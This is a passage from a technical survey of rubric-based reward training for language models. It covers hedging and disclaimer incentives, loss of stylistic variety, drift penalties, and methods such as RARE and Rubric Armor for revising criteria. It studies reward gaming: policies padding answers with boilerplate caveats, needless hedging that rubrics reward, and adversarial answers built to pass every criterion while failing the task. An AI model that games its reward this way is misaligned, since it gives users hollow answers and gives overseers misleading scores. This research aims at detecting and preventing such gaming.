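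For example, if 60 percent of prompts give a point for a hedge and 20 percent deduct one, hedging every answer gains an average of 0.4 points per prompt. The deduction would have to exceed three points before hedging every answer lowered the average reward. A policy that hedged only where hedges earn a point would gain 0.6, which is just 0.2 more. In general, when hedging every answer raises the reward, the extra gain from hedging selectively is at most qv, the fraction of prompts that penalize a hedge times the size of the deduction. If no prompt penalizes a needless hedge, the extra gain is zero, and training does not reward the policy for learning when a hedge is called for.

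Most policies can partly tell which prompts reward a hedge and which penalize it. If every prompt does one or the other, the policy does best by hedging whenever the chance of a reward is above v/(w + v), where w is the size of the reward and v is the size of the penalty. If the two are equal, the threshold is one half. If the penalty is a quarter of the reward, the threshold falls to one fifth, so the policy should hedge even when it is fairly sure that the prompt doesn't call for it.

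### Rewards for caution in HealthBench

The clinicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria covered uncertainty directly, as one of the benchmark's seven themes. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, say this theme tests whether a model expresses doubt when a case is ambiguous or the evidence is weak. The mistake they mention is overconfidence, but their description of the emergency theme covers errors in both directions, because unnecessary hospital visits burden the health system.

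According to Agnoli and colleagues, HealthBench's accuracy criteria cover both medically correct content and hedging when the evidence is uncertain. A model could therefore raise its accuracy score somewhat by adding hedges, without getting any more facts right.

In one of Ravichandran and colleagues' examples, a user demands a final answer on the cause of a headache but refuses to give more details. The assistant replies that it can't diagnose the problem from so little information, lists possible causes from dehydration to infection, and recommends seeing a professional. The reply earns five points for appropriate hedging and another five under a criterion that requires it to answer the query and recommend professional advice.

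The hedge is right here, since nobody could diagnose that headache. But the explanation for the second five points mentions only the recommendation, and the user never got a cause. The paragraph would also answer a question about dizziness if one word changed. The researchers work for the company that makes the assistant, so the example illustrates the criteria better than it demonstrates the assistant's quality.

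HealthBench's format allows penalties for needless hedging. In the conversations that Agnoli and colleagues used, about 30 percent of the criteria describe content to avoid. One, for example, deducts eight points for advice to take a double dose of warfarin after missing one. A developer training on such criteria would need to know how often a penalty for needless hedging appears alongside the rewards for hedging, because that determines whether pw exceeds qv.

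### Disclaimers before and after training

Mahmoud treated safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider before taking any action, as a separate category of procedural criteria and measured what happened to them in the medical run with the strong grader.

| | Medical test prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer criteria, share of total weight | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Disclaimer criteria met before training | 25.6% | 45.4% |
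| Disclaimer criteria met after training | 60.4% | 56.2% |
| Safety rating without the rubric, before training (1–7) | 5.76 | 5.11 |
| Safety rating without the rubric, after training (1–7) | 5.61 | 5.14 |

On the medical prompts, criteria that required a disclaimer gained by far the most of any category. They had 8.4 percent of the weight but produced about 2.9 of the 13.5 points by which the total score rose, roughly a fifth. Criteria that required a specific medical statement gained only 12.5 percentage points. Disclaimers probably gained more because recommending a doctor takes no medical knowledge. On HealthBench, disclaimers again gained the most, though barely more than criteria that required a list of items.

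The safety rating didn't improve with the disclaimers, even though a top score required "appropriate caveats" and no harmful guidance, and a middling score meant that important caveats were missing. Perhaps the judges thought other caveats were important. Or the new disclaimers may have helped a little, but the extra errors in longer answers offset the gain. The ratings don't show whether either explanation is right. Mahmoud remarked that boilerplate could satisfy such criteria and so earn the reward, but gave no count of how many disclaimers were boilerplate.

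Mahmoud also compared answers to the same prompt from different stages of training. Answers that met more disclaimer criteria made slightly more false claims (a correlation of 0.19), but the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the disclaimers (0.03). More disclaimers therefore didn't indicate less reliable medical content in these answers. This is only a rough test of whether the disclaimers were informative, because a recommendation to see a doctor may be sensible whether or not the rest of the answer is right.

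It is unclear how much of this the rubric caused. Language models hedged and apologized before anyone trained them on checklists, and Mahmoud's policy had already gone through its developer's general assistant training, so its initial 25.6 percent reflects earlier habits. The later increase happened during rubric training, but answers also nearly tripled in length, and longer answers contain more of most things, including disclaimers.

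No run in the experiment isolates the rubric's effect. That would take at least two more policies trained on the same prompts, one with the disclaimer criteria removed and one rewarded by an overall judgment. A grader without a rubric might also favor cautious medical answers. Mahmoud's categories don't measure verbal confidence, so the policy could have learned to recommend doctors more often while stating its facts as confidently as before.

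### Rubrics that discourage hedging

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a large open model released in 2025, using rubrics with the opposite tendency. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model compared pairs of its own answers using several lists of criteria. One criterion favors a single, well-defined answer when the user expects a choice. Two stricter rules, meant to prevent gaming, ban opening compliments to the user and any explanation of why the response is good.

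Neither of those two rules mentions uncertainty. Yet when the developers discuss limitations, they describe the rules as prohibiting disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". They warn that the method may favor answers that sound confident on ambiguous or subjective questions, and that the model "may occasionally overstate certainty". Either the full set of rules was broader than the two examples, or a ban on self-assessment also discouraged honest doubt. The developers present this as a plausible side effect and don't report how often it occurred.

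In the formula, criteria like these make w small and v large, so the best policy never hedges. Readers learn no more from that than from constant hedging. If the model is right 80 percent of the time and always sounds certain, readers can't use its tone to tell which answers are right.

The two cases also make it unlikely that models trained with rubrics have a fixed tendency to hedge. Developers can train away empty caveats, but they may lose useful ones too.

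### Auditing the paperwork

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, described a similar problem in institutions in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditors often can't inspect the work itself, such as teaching or medical care, so they inspect the organization's systems for controlling it and the records those systems produce. Organizations respond by making themselves easy to audit. The audit then provides reassurance whether or not the work has improved.

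A grader sees the whole answer, so it can judge a criterion like "presents another view" much better than an auditor could. A capable grader can read the counterargument and decide whether it is serious, so a better criterion could prevent many token counterarguments. The comparison with an auditor fits uncertainty better, because the grader sees a sentence expressing doubt but can't tell from the answer whether the model would have expressed just as much doubt about a question it knew well.

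Power also distinguished two ways that audits go wrong. In decoupling, an organization keeps its audit paperwork separate from its real work, which takes time but changes little else. In colonization, the demands of the audit change the work itself. A disclaimer at the end of a medical answer is mostly decoupling, since the reader can skip it. An essay that gives equal space to a weak objection because the rubric requires another view is closer to colonization, which does more damage. Power was interpreting British institutions rather than measuring them, so his account helps identify the risk in rubrics but not estimate its size.

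### Making the criterion depend on the case

A conditional criterion requires a hedge only where one is warranted. A rubric for the question about warfarin and ibuprofen could omit "acknowledges uncertainty", since the danger of bleeding isn't in doubt. When the evidence on a question is mixed, a rubric could require an explanation of what is unknown and how that affects the choice, so a general reminder that everyone is different would get no credit.

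But if the rubric only stops rewarding needless hedges, hedging on every prompt still raises the score. Turning off the criterion on half the prompts halves p and leaves q at zero, so the gain is smaller but still positive. The rubric also has to penalize hedging where the answer is clear.

A trained model might be able to decide what each case calls for. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a new rubric for every turn of a conversation with a distressed user. Each rubric has weights for understanding the problem, acknowledging feelings and helping the person move forward. The weights can change between turns because somebody who first needs reassurance may later want advice. They trained the model partly on 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared.

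They then used these rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, in place of a reward based on a simulated user's emotions. The model's score on a test of emotional intelligence rose from 44.2 to 55.9 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, and from 32.0 to 37.7 with GPT-5.5. This is encouraging for an evaluative task, but the old reward wasn't the same rubric with fixed weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from adapting to the conversation. Both judges were also language models, and the researchers didn't set out to fix hedging.

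### Paired prompts

A developer can also write prompts in pairs, so that a hedge is appropriate in one answer and not in the other. In the first prompt, a parent might ask how much of a medicine to give a child without stating the child's weight. The second would state the weight and everything else that determines the dose. The first answer should explain that the dose depends on weight, and the second should give a number. For an evaluative task, the pair could be a briefing for an undecided voter, which needs the other side's case, and a one-sided speech for a debating exercise, which may not.

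With equal rewards and penalties, p and q are both one half, and always hedging earns as much as never hedging. A policy that recognizes the right version 80 percent of the time earns 0.3w more per prompt than either, so the rubric now rewards telling the versions apart.

Pairing may also work better than heavier penalties under GRPO, because a criterion's weight cancels out when only that criterion varies among the answers to a prompt. The balance then depends on how many prompts push the model in each direction, which pairing changes. In practice other criteria vary too, so the weights keep some influence.

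The policy might learn a superficial difference between the versions. If every prompt that deserves a direct answer contains a number, it could learn to answer confidently whenever a prompt contains one. The pairs would have to vary a lot in wording to prevent that, and someone with medical knowledge would have to check that the supposedly clear cases are clear.

### Scoring stated confidence

The most direct repair is to have the policy state the probability c that its answer is right and then score that number. A standard penalty, the Brier score, is the squared distance from what happened:

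penalty = (c − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is s, the average penalty is lowest when c equals s, so an honest estimate does better on average than one that is too high or too low.

In the earlier example, a model that gave every answer 100 percent confidence would have an average penalty of 0.20, and one that gave every answer 80 percent would have 0.16. The model that hedged 25 of its answers could give those 40 percent and the rest 93 percent, which would lower its penalty to about 0.11. A model that gave all its correct answers 100 percent and all its wrong ones zero would have no penalty. The penalty therefore ranks the informative models ahead of the one that hedges every answer, which the criterion "acknowledges uncertainty" did not do.

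The score covers only the stated probability, so the policy could still add boilerplate around it. It could also write answers so vague that they are almost always right, unless the reward separately requires them to be useful.

The main difficulty is that the score can't be computed without z. For some questions, an answer key provides it. For a diagnosis that no test ever confirms, a grader's verdict might have to be used instead, and the policy would then learn to predict the grader's verdict. For a eulogy, the policy could at best predict how likely listeners are to approve, and the developer would need their reactions to check that prediction.

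## Loss of variety in style and content

A stock caveat is a minor flaw in one answer but more noticeable when a policy puts it in every answer. Researchers call this loss of variety homogenization, a term that covers several different problems.

| Kind of sameness | Example | Could a fixed rubric cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Within one answer | Every paragraph of a story has the same pace and mood | Yes, if the criteria favor an even structure or tone |
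| Across answers to one prompt | Ten eulogies for the same man all build up to the same lesson | Yes, because all ten compete under the same criteria |
| Across prompts | Eulogies for very different people end with the same consolation | Yes, especially if the rubrics share generic criteria |
| Across models | Models from several companies offer the same metaphor | Only if the companies share rubrics, graders or training data |

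Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, distinguishes variety across several answers from a range of views within a single answer, and cites evidence that current models favor the latter. A rubric could strengthen this tendency. If a rubric for a question about school uniforms gives a point for each of five arguments, each answer will tend to cover more of them. That helps someone who asks once, but all the answers will become the same survey of five arguments.

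### What a drift penalty preserves

Rubric training doesn't have to reduce variety. Suppose a developer uses the standard penalty for drifting from the starting model, with strength β. The policy with the highest average reward after the penalty is then:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π₀ is the starting model and r is the reward. Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out when comparing two styles, A and B:

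π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

If plain and ornate eulogies earn equal rewards, the last factor is 1, so the policy writes them in the same proportions as before. But a modest difference in reward has a large effect. If plain eulogies score 0.2 lower and β is 0.05, their odds fall by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. A policy that wrote half its eulogies plainly would now write less than 2 percent of them that way. On the bus driver's rubric, leaving out sensory detail lowers the score by nearly 0.2.

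*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this kind of penalty to prove that a policy can't collapse onto a few answers, because every answer the starting model might have given keeps some probability. That probability can be tiny, though. In the example, a family that requested eight eulogies would have about a 14 percent chance of getting at least one that was plain.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyzes a penalty that measures drift in the opposite direction, which penalizes the policy more for abandoning something the starting model did. With the same numbers, plain eulogies would keep about an 11 percent share. The paper shows that a large enough reward gap relative to β still concentrates the policy on one strategy. The paper covers tasks with automatic checks, but this part of its argument doesn't depend on where the reward comes from.

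### Why ties don't always last

Some developers leave out the drift penalty. In *RISE-RL* (2026), Hou, Liu and colleagues set it to zero and also gave no bonus for unpredictable word choices. Without a penalty, any mixture of the top-scoring styles earns the same average reward, so the objective does not favor keeping the original proportions. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to narrow to the goal of maximizing average reward, which a drift penalty counteracts but does not change.

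Training can eliminate a style by chance, even if it scores as well as the others. Hou and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt. A style that the policy uses one time in ten will be missing from 43 percent of groups that size, compared with about 0.1 percent of groups of 64. Random differences in quality and grading will also favor one style in one batch and another in the next. These differences cancel out on average, but a style that has become very rare hardly ever appears in a group, so training has little chance to reinforce it.

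Exact ties are also unlikely, because the grader may slightly prefer familiar prose. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that people who compare answers systematically favor familiar text, and a language model trained on their choices could acquire the same preference. With β at 0.05, a 0.02-point preference would cut the odds of the less familiar style by about a third. Without a penalty, the gap would keep pushing the policy toward the familiar style throughout training. GRPO can make this worse by magnifying tiny differences between otherwise tied answers.

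Generic criteria make responses to different prompts more alike. A criterion that rewards vivid sensory detail in every piece of writing pushes a ghost story, a wedding toast and a letter of complaint toward the same style. Prompt-specific rubrics can avoid this if their criteria differ in substance. *Writer-R1* (2026) describes writing rubrics that separate required properties from optional choices of style, so that texts with different arguments and structures can meet the same specification. This should lead to more texts with nearly equal scores, but whether the model keeps the different styles also depends on the drift penalty, the group size and the grader.

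### Stories before and after rubric training

*Rubric Curriculum RL* provides some evidence of narrowing in short fiction. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a fixed rubric and measured its entropy, or how unpredictable its word choices were. The entropy ratio, apparently relative to the starting model, was 0.73 with the fixed rubric and 0.93 with a method that added criteria gradually. The second method also compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them separately, so the difference can't be attributed to the changing criteria alone.

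Entropy measures how unpredictable a model's word choices are, which can differ from how much variety a reader would notice. A model could choose its adjectives unpredictably while repeating the same plot, or tell very different stories in predictable sentences. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary experiments in which meaningful differences between answers didn't necessarily disappear during training, although other studies had found that entropy falls.

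Hou and colleagues examined both quality and variety more directly, comparing a starting model, ordinary rubric training and their own method, RISE-RL, using about 17,400 writing prompts, each with its own rubric. RISE-RL identifies up to five important criteria that the policy's answers often miss and adds them to the prompt as hints. It keeps the resulting answers that beat the policy's usual average, then trains the policy to write such answers without the hints. In the writing runs, the hints stopped after 80 steps and ordinary rubric training continued.

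| Benchmark and model size | Starting model | Ordinary rubric training | RISE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench, 4 billion | 56.1 | 70.9 | 72.2 |
| WritingBench, 14 billion | 63.2 | 76.9 | 77.4 |
| CreativeWriting-V3, 4 billion | 40.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| CreativeWriting-V3, 14 billion | 64.9 | 64.9 | 71.0 |

Ordinary rubric training raised the larger model's WritingBench score by almost 14 points but left its CreativeWriting-V3 score unchanged. WritingBench covers practical writing tasks and, like the training, uses criteria written for each prompt, so it may reward the skill the model was trained on most.

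A breakdown of CreativeWriting-V3 scores, apparently for the larger model, shows gains and losses that nearly cancel out. After ordinary rubric training, stories followed instructions better (16.0 to 16.7) and had more emotional complexity (12.0 to 12.5). But their sentences flowed less naturally (13.7 to 13.2), and they scored higher, which is worse, for purple prose (7.8 to 8.8) and overwrought writing (8.4 to 9.7). RISE-RL improved on the starting model on all five measures. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the writing quality, so the scores don't show whether readers would agree.

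To compare variety, Hou and colleagues used each method to generate six answers to each of 32 creative prompts. They had DeepSeek-V4-Pro compare two sets of six at a time, without labels showing which method had produced them, and judge which set was more varied in wording, organization, perspective, tone and imagery. It could give either set an advantage of up to three points. They repeated each comparison with the sets and the answers within them in three different orders.

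RISE-RL scored 5.8 percent higher on overall diversity than the 4-billion-parameter starting model. The score measures the judge's preference, so this is not a 5.8 percent increase in the variety of the stories. If the starting model scored near the middle of the scale, the gain is less than a fifth of a point, where one full point means "slightly more diverse". The paper says that standard reinforcement learning sometimes "suffers from diversity collapse", but it gives the result for ordinary rubric training only in a plot. The study is therefore better evidence that rubric training can avoid losing variety than that it usually causes a loss.

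The paper also includes one story from each method, written by the larger model. The prompt asked for a day in a gladiator's life without a combat scene. The starting model and RISE-RL both produced stories titled "The Weight of the Gladius", and both stories connect the gladiator's sword to his father. The title appeared without rubric training, so it probably reflects a habit of the starting model. The stories from ordinary rubric training and RISE-RL both include a fight despite the instruction, and both end with notes on how they handled the sensory details and political themes. Those notes look more like a product of the rubrics, although single samples can't establish that.

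### Narrowing before any rubric

Li and colleagues traced similar habits back through the training of OLMo 32B, an open model with a released version from each stage. They gave each version the openings of human stories and compared its continuations with the real ones. The largest group of stories was 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, published between 1945 and 2019. The others came from writing workshops and a website where anyone can publish.

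One measure was how unevenly a story moves between topics. Human writers often stay with a subject for several sentences and then jump, while a flatter story moves in steps of similar size. Another was how much the style varied from story to story. The results for *The New Yorker* were:

| | Human writers | After learning to predict text | After imitating good answers | After preference training | After training with automatic checks |
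|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variety of style across stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The writing became emotionally flatter too. An automatic classifier labeled about 20 percent of the human sentences as expressing conflict, compared with 47 percent for the model trained only to predict text and 7.5 percent for the final version. Stylistic variation among five continuations of the same opening also fell to about 40 percent of its original level.

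The final model also used nearly the same style for all three kinds of fiction. On a measure of stylistic distance, the largest difference between the groups of human-written stories was 0.61, but between the model's continuations of them it was only 0.01. The study therefore found less variety within stories, across answers to one prompt and across prompts.

The narrowing could be seen as good editing, since the first version's style varied six times as much as that of the human writers, and some narrowing was presumably an improvement. Li and colleagues respond that training reduced the variety to below the human level, and that the final model moved furthest from *The New Yorker*, the most heavily edited of the three sources. This is a fair reply, but they didn't ask readers whether the stories seemed flat, and the measurements come from models trained largely on web text.

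Rubrics caused none of this narrowing. The last stage, reinforcement learning, used automatic checks, and most of the measured narrowing had happened before it. Li and colleagues write that every stage narrowed the stories further, but the last stage made almost no difference on either measure in the table. The first comparison is less clean than the later ones because the earliest version received only the opening of a story, while the later versions also received an instruction to continue it.

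These results still matter for rubric training, which usually starts from a model that has already been through similar stages. If training penalizes drift from that starting model, a style that was already rare stays rare even when the rubric scores it no lower than other styles. A model that shows little variety after rubric training may therefore have lacked it beforehand.

### The same metaphor from different models

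*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the best-known study of sameness across models, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. It reported that the answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. It described a long-term risk to human creativity and argued that developers would have to change how they train models.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers. A weaver appeared in 13.6 percent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and many rarer comparisons also appeared. In answers from the original researchers' collection, a river appeared in 90.2 percent and weaving in 3.3 percent. The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, but answers dominated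 by one metaphor are hardly more varied than answers dominated by two.

Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the study's main measurement is more serious. *Artificial Hivemind* converted answers into lists of numbers and treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. For comparison, it used answers to unrelated prompts, which have little in common. When they instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20 to 32 percent of the pairs also exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. But much of what looked like convergence came from answering the same question.

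Neither study has a human comparison group. English speakers have long compared time to a river, and people asked for a quick metaphor might do so nearly as often as the models did. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

Neither study varied the training, so neither isolates the effect of rubrics. Similar training text and methods might explain why models from three companies produce similar outputs, but one company's rubric couldn't. Rubrics could contribute to this similarity in the future if many developers trained on the same public collection of criteria with the same open grader.

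### When sameness is a fault

Jain and colleagues argue that researchers must decide which differences matter for a task before they can measure homogenization properly. They divide tasks into eight types. A factual question with one answer, such as the capital of France, should get the same answer every time. A mathematical problem allows different methods but not different final answers, and creative writing benefits from differences in plot, setting or tone. Swapping synonyms doesn't add meaningful variety to any of these tasks.

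In a test of this idea, 22 people labeled 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as the same or meaningfully different. Half received the definition for that type of task and half only a general one, but the two halves mostly agreed. Language models given the specific definitions matched people's labels closely, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.63 for a measure based on vocabulary. People agreed least on creative writing, at 74 percent. The study included only five creative prompts, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that readers may disagree about whether two stories are meaningfully different as well as about which is better.

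The same topic can require consistency on some points and variety on others. Dhingra's example is a person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The answer should be consistent about drug interactions and safe doses, but it should offer a range of treatments. A rubric could allow for this by specifying the facts and leaving the choice of treatments open.

The loss of variety in eulogies is collective, since a family that needs one good speech loses nothing if another family across the country gets a similar one. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI improved individual stories but made the stories as a group more alike. Ordinary rubric rewards measure only the individual benefit, because the grader scores each answer separately.

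Researchers also disagree about whether greater variety lowers quality. Jain and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to vary its answers in ways that suited each task. When they measured diversity by vocabulary and quality by a reward model's scores, more diverse answers scored much lower on quality. The drop nearly disappeared when they used their own definition of diversity and had language models score quality with prompt-specific checklists.

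They conclude that the apparent trade-off may come from poor measurement. Perhaps the reward model was penalizing unusual answers. But a checklist can also miss a real decline in quality, as the medical experiments showed, so a good checklist score doesn't establish that the varied answers are as good as the usual ones. Readers would have to compare them.

### Paying for difference

A developer can reward an answer for being unlike the others in its group. One simple way is to multiply its rubric score by d, the share of the other answers that differ from it:

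reward = r × d

Suppose seven of eight eulogies take the same approach and score 0.9, while the eighth takes a different approach and scores 0.4. Each of the seven differs from only one of the other seven answers, so its reward is 0.9 × 1/7, or 0.13. The unusual eulogy differs from all the others, so it keeps its full 0.4 and gets the only positive advantage, although it is much worse. A small bonus for difference would have a milder effect, but the developer would have to decide how much quality to give up for variety. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) makes a related criticism, calling earlier diversity terms ad hoc because they came without a theory of how strong they needed to be.

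The measure of difference is also a proxy that a policy can exploit. The policy can use rare words if the measure compares vocabulary, or learn eight stock plots and rotate them if it compares plots. Jain and colleagues describe DARLING, a 2025 method that rewards quality and diversity together, as using one definition of diversity for every task. In preliminary experiments, they replaced that definition with their task-specific judges. The change produced more meaningful differences than either the original method or ordinary GRPO, and let training discourage variety where only one answer was right.

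*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, which reduces the reward for common outcomes. The policy then produces outcomes in proportion to their original rewards. If three styles of eulogy scored 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, it would use them 50, 37.5 and 12.5 percent of the time. The second style would stay in use, but one eulogy in eight would be in the style that scored only 0.2. The method also requires a way to decide which outputs count as the same outcome. This is easy for a puzzle with a few solutions but hard for eulogies, since no two have the same wording.

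### Whether "be original" works as a criterion

A criterion such as "the metaphor is original" might discourage the most obvious clichés, since a capable grader can recognize that comparing time to a river is common. But originality depends on what else has been written, and the grader usually sees only one answer at a time.

In the metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, a pickpocket appeared in 123 of the 750 answers and a sculptor in 138. A grader reading the pickpocket comparison for the first time might reasonably credit it as fresh, so a policy rewarded for originality could learn to use it every time and get full marks for each answer. If the rubric banned rivers, the policy might only switch to the next most common comparison.

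Asking a model for varied answers works better when it has the other answers in context. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased the measured variety of answers. Jain and colleagues had models write several answers at once, or write a new one with the earlier ones still in context, and told them which elements to change, including genre, point of view and structure for stories. This produced more meaningful differences than a general request for diversity. On factual questions with one right answer, the general request produced about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong, while the task-specific instructions kept GPT-4o to a single answer.

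A rubric's grader could likewise compare all the answers in a group and credit only those that offer something the others lack. This would encourage variety among answers to the same prompt, but the grader would also need to see answers to other prompts to detect, for example, that the policy was ending every eulogy the same way.

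## Revising the criteria before and during training

Most rubric rewards use the same criteria throughout training. Padding, boilerplate and stock consolation may therefore result from written criteria in general, or only from criteria that nobody revises after a policy learns to exploit them.

People who grade by hand tend to revise their criteria as they go. Shreya Shankar and colleagues saw this in 2024 when people graded the outputs of language models, and called it criteria drift. The graders needed criteria to grade with, but they learned what they wanted partly by grading. Sadler's markers similarly found that a quality they had never listed was crucial to an essay. A family might ask for sensory detail in the bus driver's eulogy, read four drafts that all describe the smell of diesel, and realize that they want less detail. A rubric written before anyone has seen an answer can't include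 such revisions.

### New criteria from the policy's own answers

A developer can imitate criteria drift by having a model read the policy's answers during training and add to the rubric. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei et al., 2025) derives new criteria by comparing the policy's current answers with reference answers. For example, if the policy had started ending every eulogy with a note on how it handled the sensory details, comparing one with a eulogy that has no such note would reveal the habit, and a new criterion could penalize it.

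*DR Tulu* (2025), by Shao and colleagues, applied evolving rubrics to research reports. Tian and colleagues later adapted the method for video scripts. In their version, the original criteria always count. For each prompt, a model reads eight current answers and writes one to five further criteria, and the grader scores the answers on all of them. The program discards any added criterion on which all eight answers scored the same. It keeps up to five of the rest, choosing those with the widest spread of scores, for the next time the prompt comes up.

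This rule keeps the rubric informative, but a criterion can split the group and still be irrelevant to quality. If four of eight eulogies mention the weather, "mentions the weather" has the widest possible spread for a yes-or-no criterion. The method depends on the model not proposing such criteria.

In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues focused on the best answers. Training reinforces whatever scores highest, so mistakes in ranking the strongest answers do the most damage. A rubric that only separates bad answers from decent ones also stops giving a useful signal once the policy writes decent ones. The researchers therefore refined each rubric by comparing strong answers with one another to find criteria that separate excellent answers from good ones.

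### Replacing criteria that every answer meets

Tian and colleagues' own method, RARE, replaces only criteria that every answer in a group meets, since these cancel out of the advantages. The policy writes eight scripts for a video request, and the grader scores them. If all eight get full marks on a criterion, a second model looks for a difference in quality that the rest of the rubric doesn't cover. It then writes a criterion for that difference, with the same maximum score as the old one. RARE can replace up to three criteria at a time. The grader rescores the same eight scripts before the program updates the policy. Criteria that no script meets stay in the rubric, because they may describe something the policy still has to learn.

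In one example, eight scripts for a ghost story all got full marks for including what the request asked for. They were then scored on a new criterion, whether the ending explains the earlier clues. One script kept full marks, while another got zero because it revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 5,400 requests and tested it on 596 others. They compared new criteria that describe a desirable quality with new criteria that describe a flaw in the current scripts.

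| Training signal | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.7 |
| Adapted *DR Tulu* method | 70.4 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 72.0 |
| One fixed rubric per type of video | 72.8 |
| RARE, new criteria describe qualities | 74.0 |
| RARE, a mixture of both | 74.6 |
| RARE, new criteria describe flaws | 75.8 |

Flaws are hard to list in advance, but the success of criteria about them suggests a way around this, since here the model could find the flaws in the scripts.

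GPT-5.4 gave these scores, using twelve fixed measures. It had also written both the original rubrics and the replacements. The fixed-rubric policies trained on GPT-5.4's criteria too, but the RARE policies trained on many more, so part of their lead could come from a closer fit to GPT-5.4's preferences.

Tian and colleagues therefore had five doctoral students in computer science compare 60 pairs of scripts, without knowing which method had produced each script. Three students read each pair. The majority preferred the script from the flaw-based method in 38 cases and the one from the fixed rubric in 13, with no winner in the other nine. This is unusually direct evidence for an evaluative task, because people judged the scripts and the study compared revised criteria with fixed ones. But the students weren't screenwriters, the scripts came from only one of the four training runs, and the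 students' instructions named much the same qualities as GPT-5.4's measures.

The benefit was smaller on general writing. On WritingBench, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, training with a fixed rubric raised the starting model's score from 8.22 to 8.26 out of 10, and training with RARE raised it to 8.34.

Some new criteria also stop distinguishing between scripts as training goes on. Tian and colleagues followed 846 criteria that had separated the scripts at first and appeared again unchanged in the second pass through the data. By then, all eight scripts got full marks on 207 of them. Replacing a criterion also ends the check on whatever it covered, but at the end of training, about 90 percent of new scripts still fully met the criteria that RARE had replaced.

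### Attacking a rubric before training

RARE can respond to a weakness only after the policy's answers have revealed it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for weaknesses before training starts by having a language model imitate a policy that games the rubric.

An attacker writes an answer meant to pass every criterion while failing the task badly, and states its defect. The ordinary grader checks that the answer passes. A quality judge, which never sees the rubric, then decides whether the stated defect is real and serious. If it is, a repair model changes the rubric as little as possible. The grader confirms that the bad answer now fails at least one criterion, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria remain. The loop runs for up to seven rounds and ends early if three in a row produce no accepted change.

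In the bus driver example, the attacker might submit the eulogy that meets every criterion. The quality judge, which sees only the family's request and the eulogy, could mark it down because a passage about the hole he leaves in everyone's heart makes a fuss of a man who hated fuss. The repair model would then add the missing criterion to the rubric. The loop would help less with a eulogy that is merely dull, because the quality judge would have to treat dullness as a serious failure, and the repair model would have to write a criterion for it that a cheap grader could apply.

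Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics by themselves on pairs of answers, mostly about knowledge, mathematics, code and safety, in which one answer was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote straight from the prompt favored the better answer 70.1 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent for the *Chasing the Tail* method and 77.1 percent after the attacks and repairs. The repaired rubrics were barely longer. Accuracy was only 71.7 percent when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers.

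The researchers then trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 real requests to chatbots, and GPT-4.1 judged the results. The repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, but the benefit varied a lot. On AlpacaEval, after a correction for length, the weakest model won 24.3 percent of comparisons with repaired rubrics and 18.2 percent with unrepaired ones. For the strongest model, the figures were 42.4 and 41.7 percent.

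No humans judged the results. A single model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, served as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so any fault it can't detect would remain uncorrected through every round.

### Rewording criteria as the policy makes mistakes

Some criteria cover the right thing but are too vague. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives an example in which a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. Under the criterion that the answer "considers the patient's location", a grader may give credit for a remark that guidelines differ between regions. That remark clearly fails if the criterion instead requires the answer to ask for the patient's location.

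Clearer wording won't correct every grading error. Fan and Yoon took answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the content it required. GPT-4o-mini still gave them credit 82 percent of the time. Fan and Yoon therefore also changed the grading so that an answer gets credit only for content it includes and supports.

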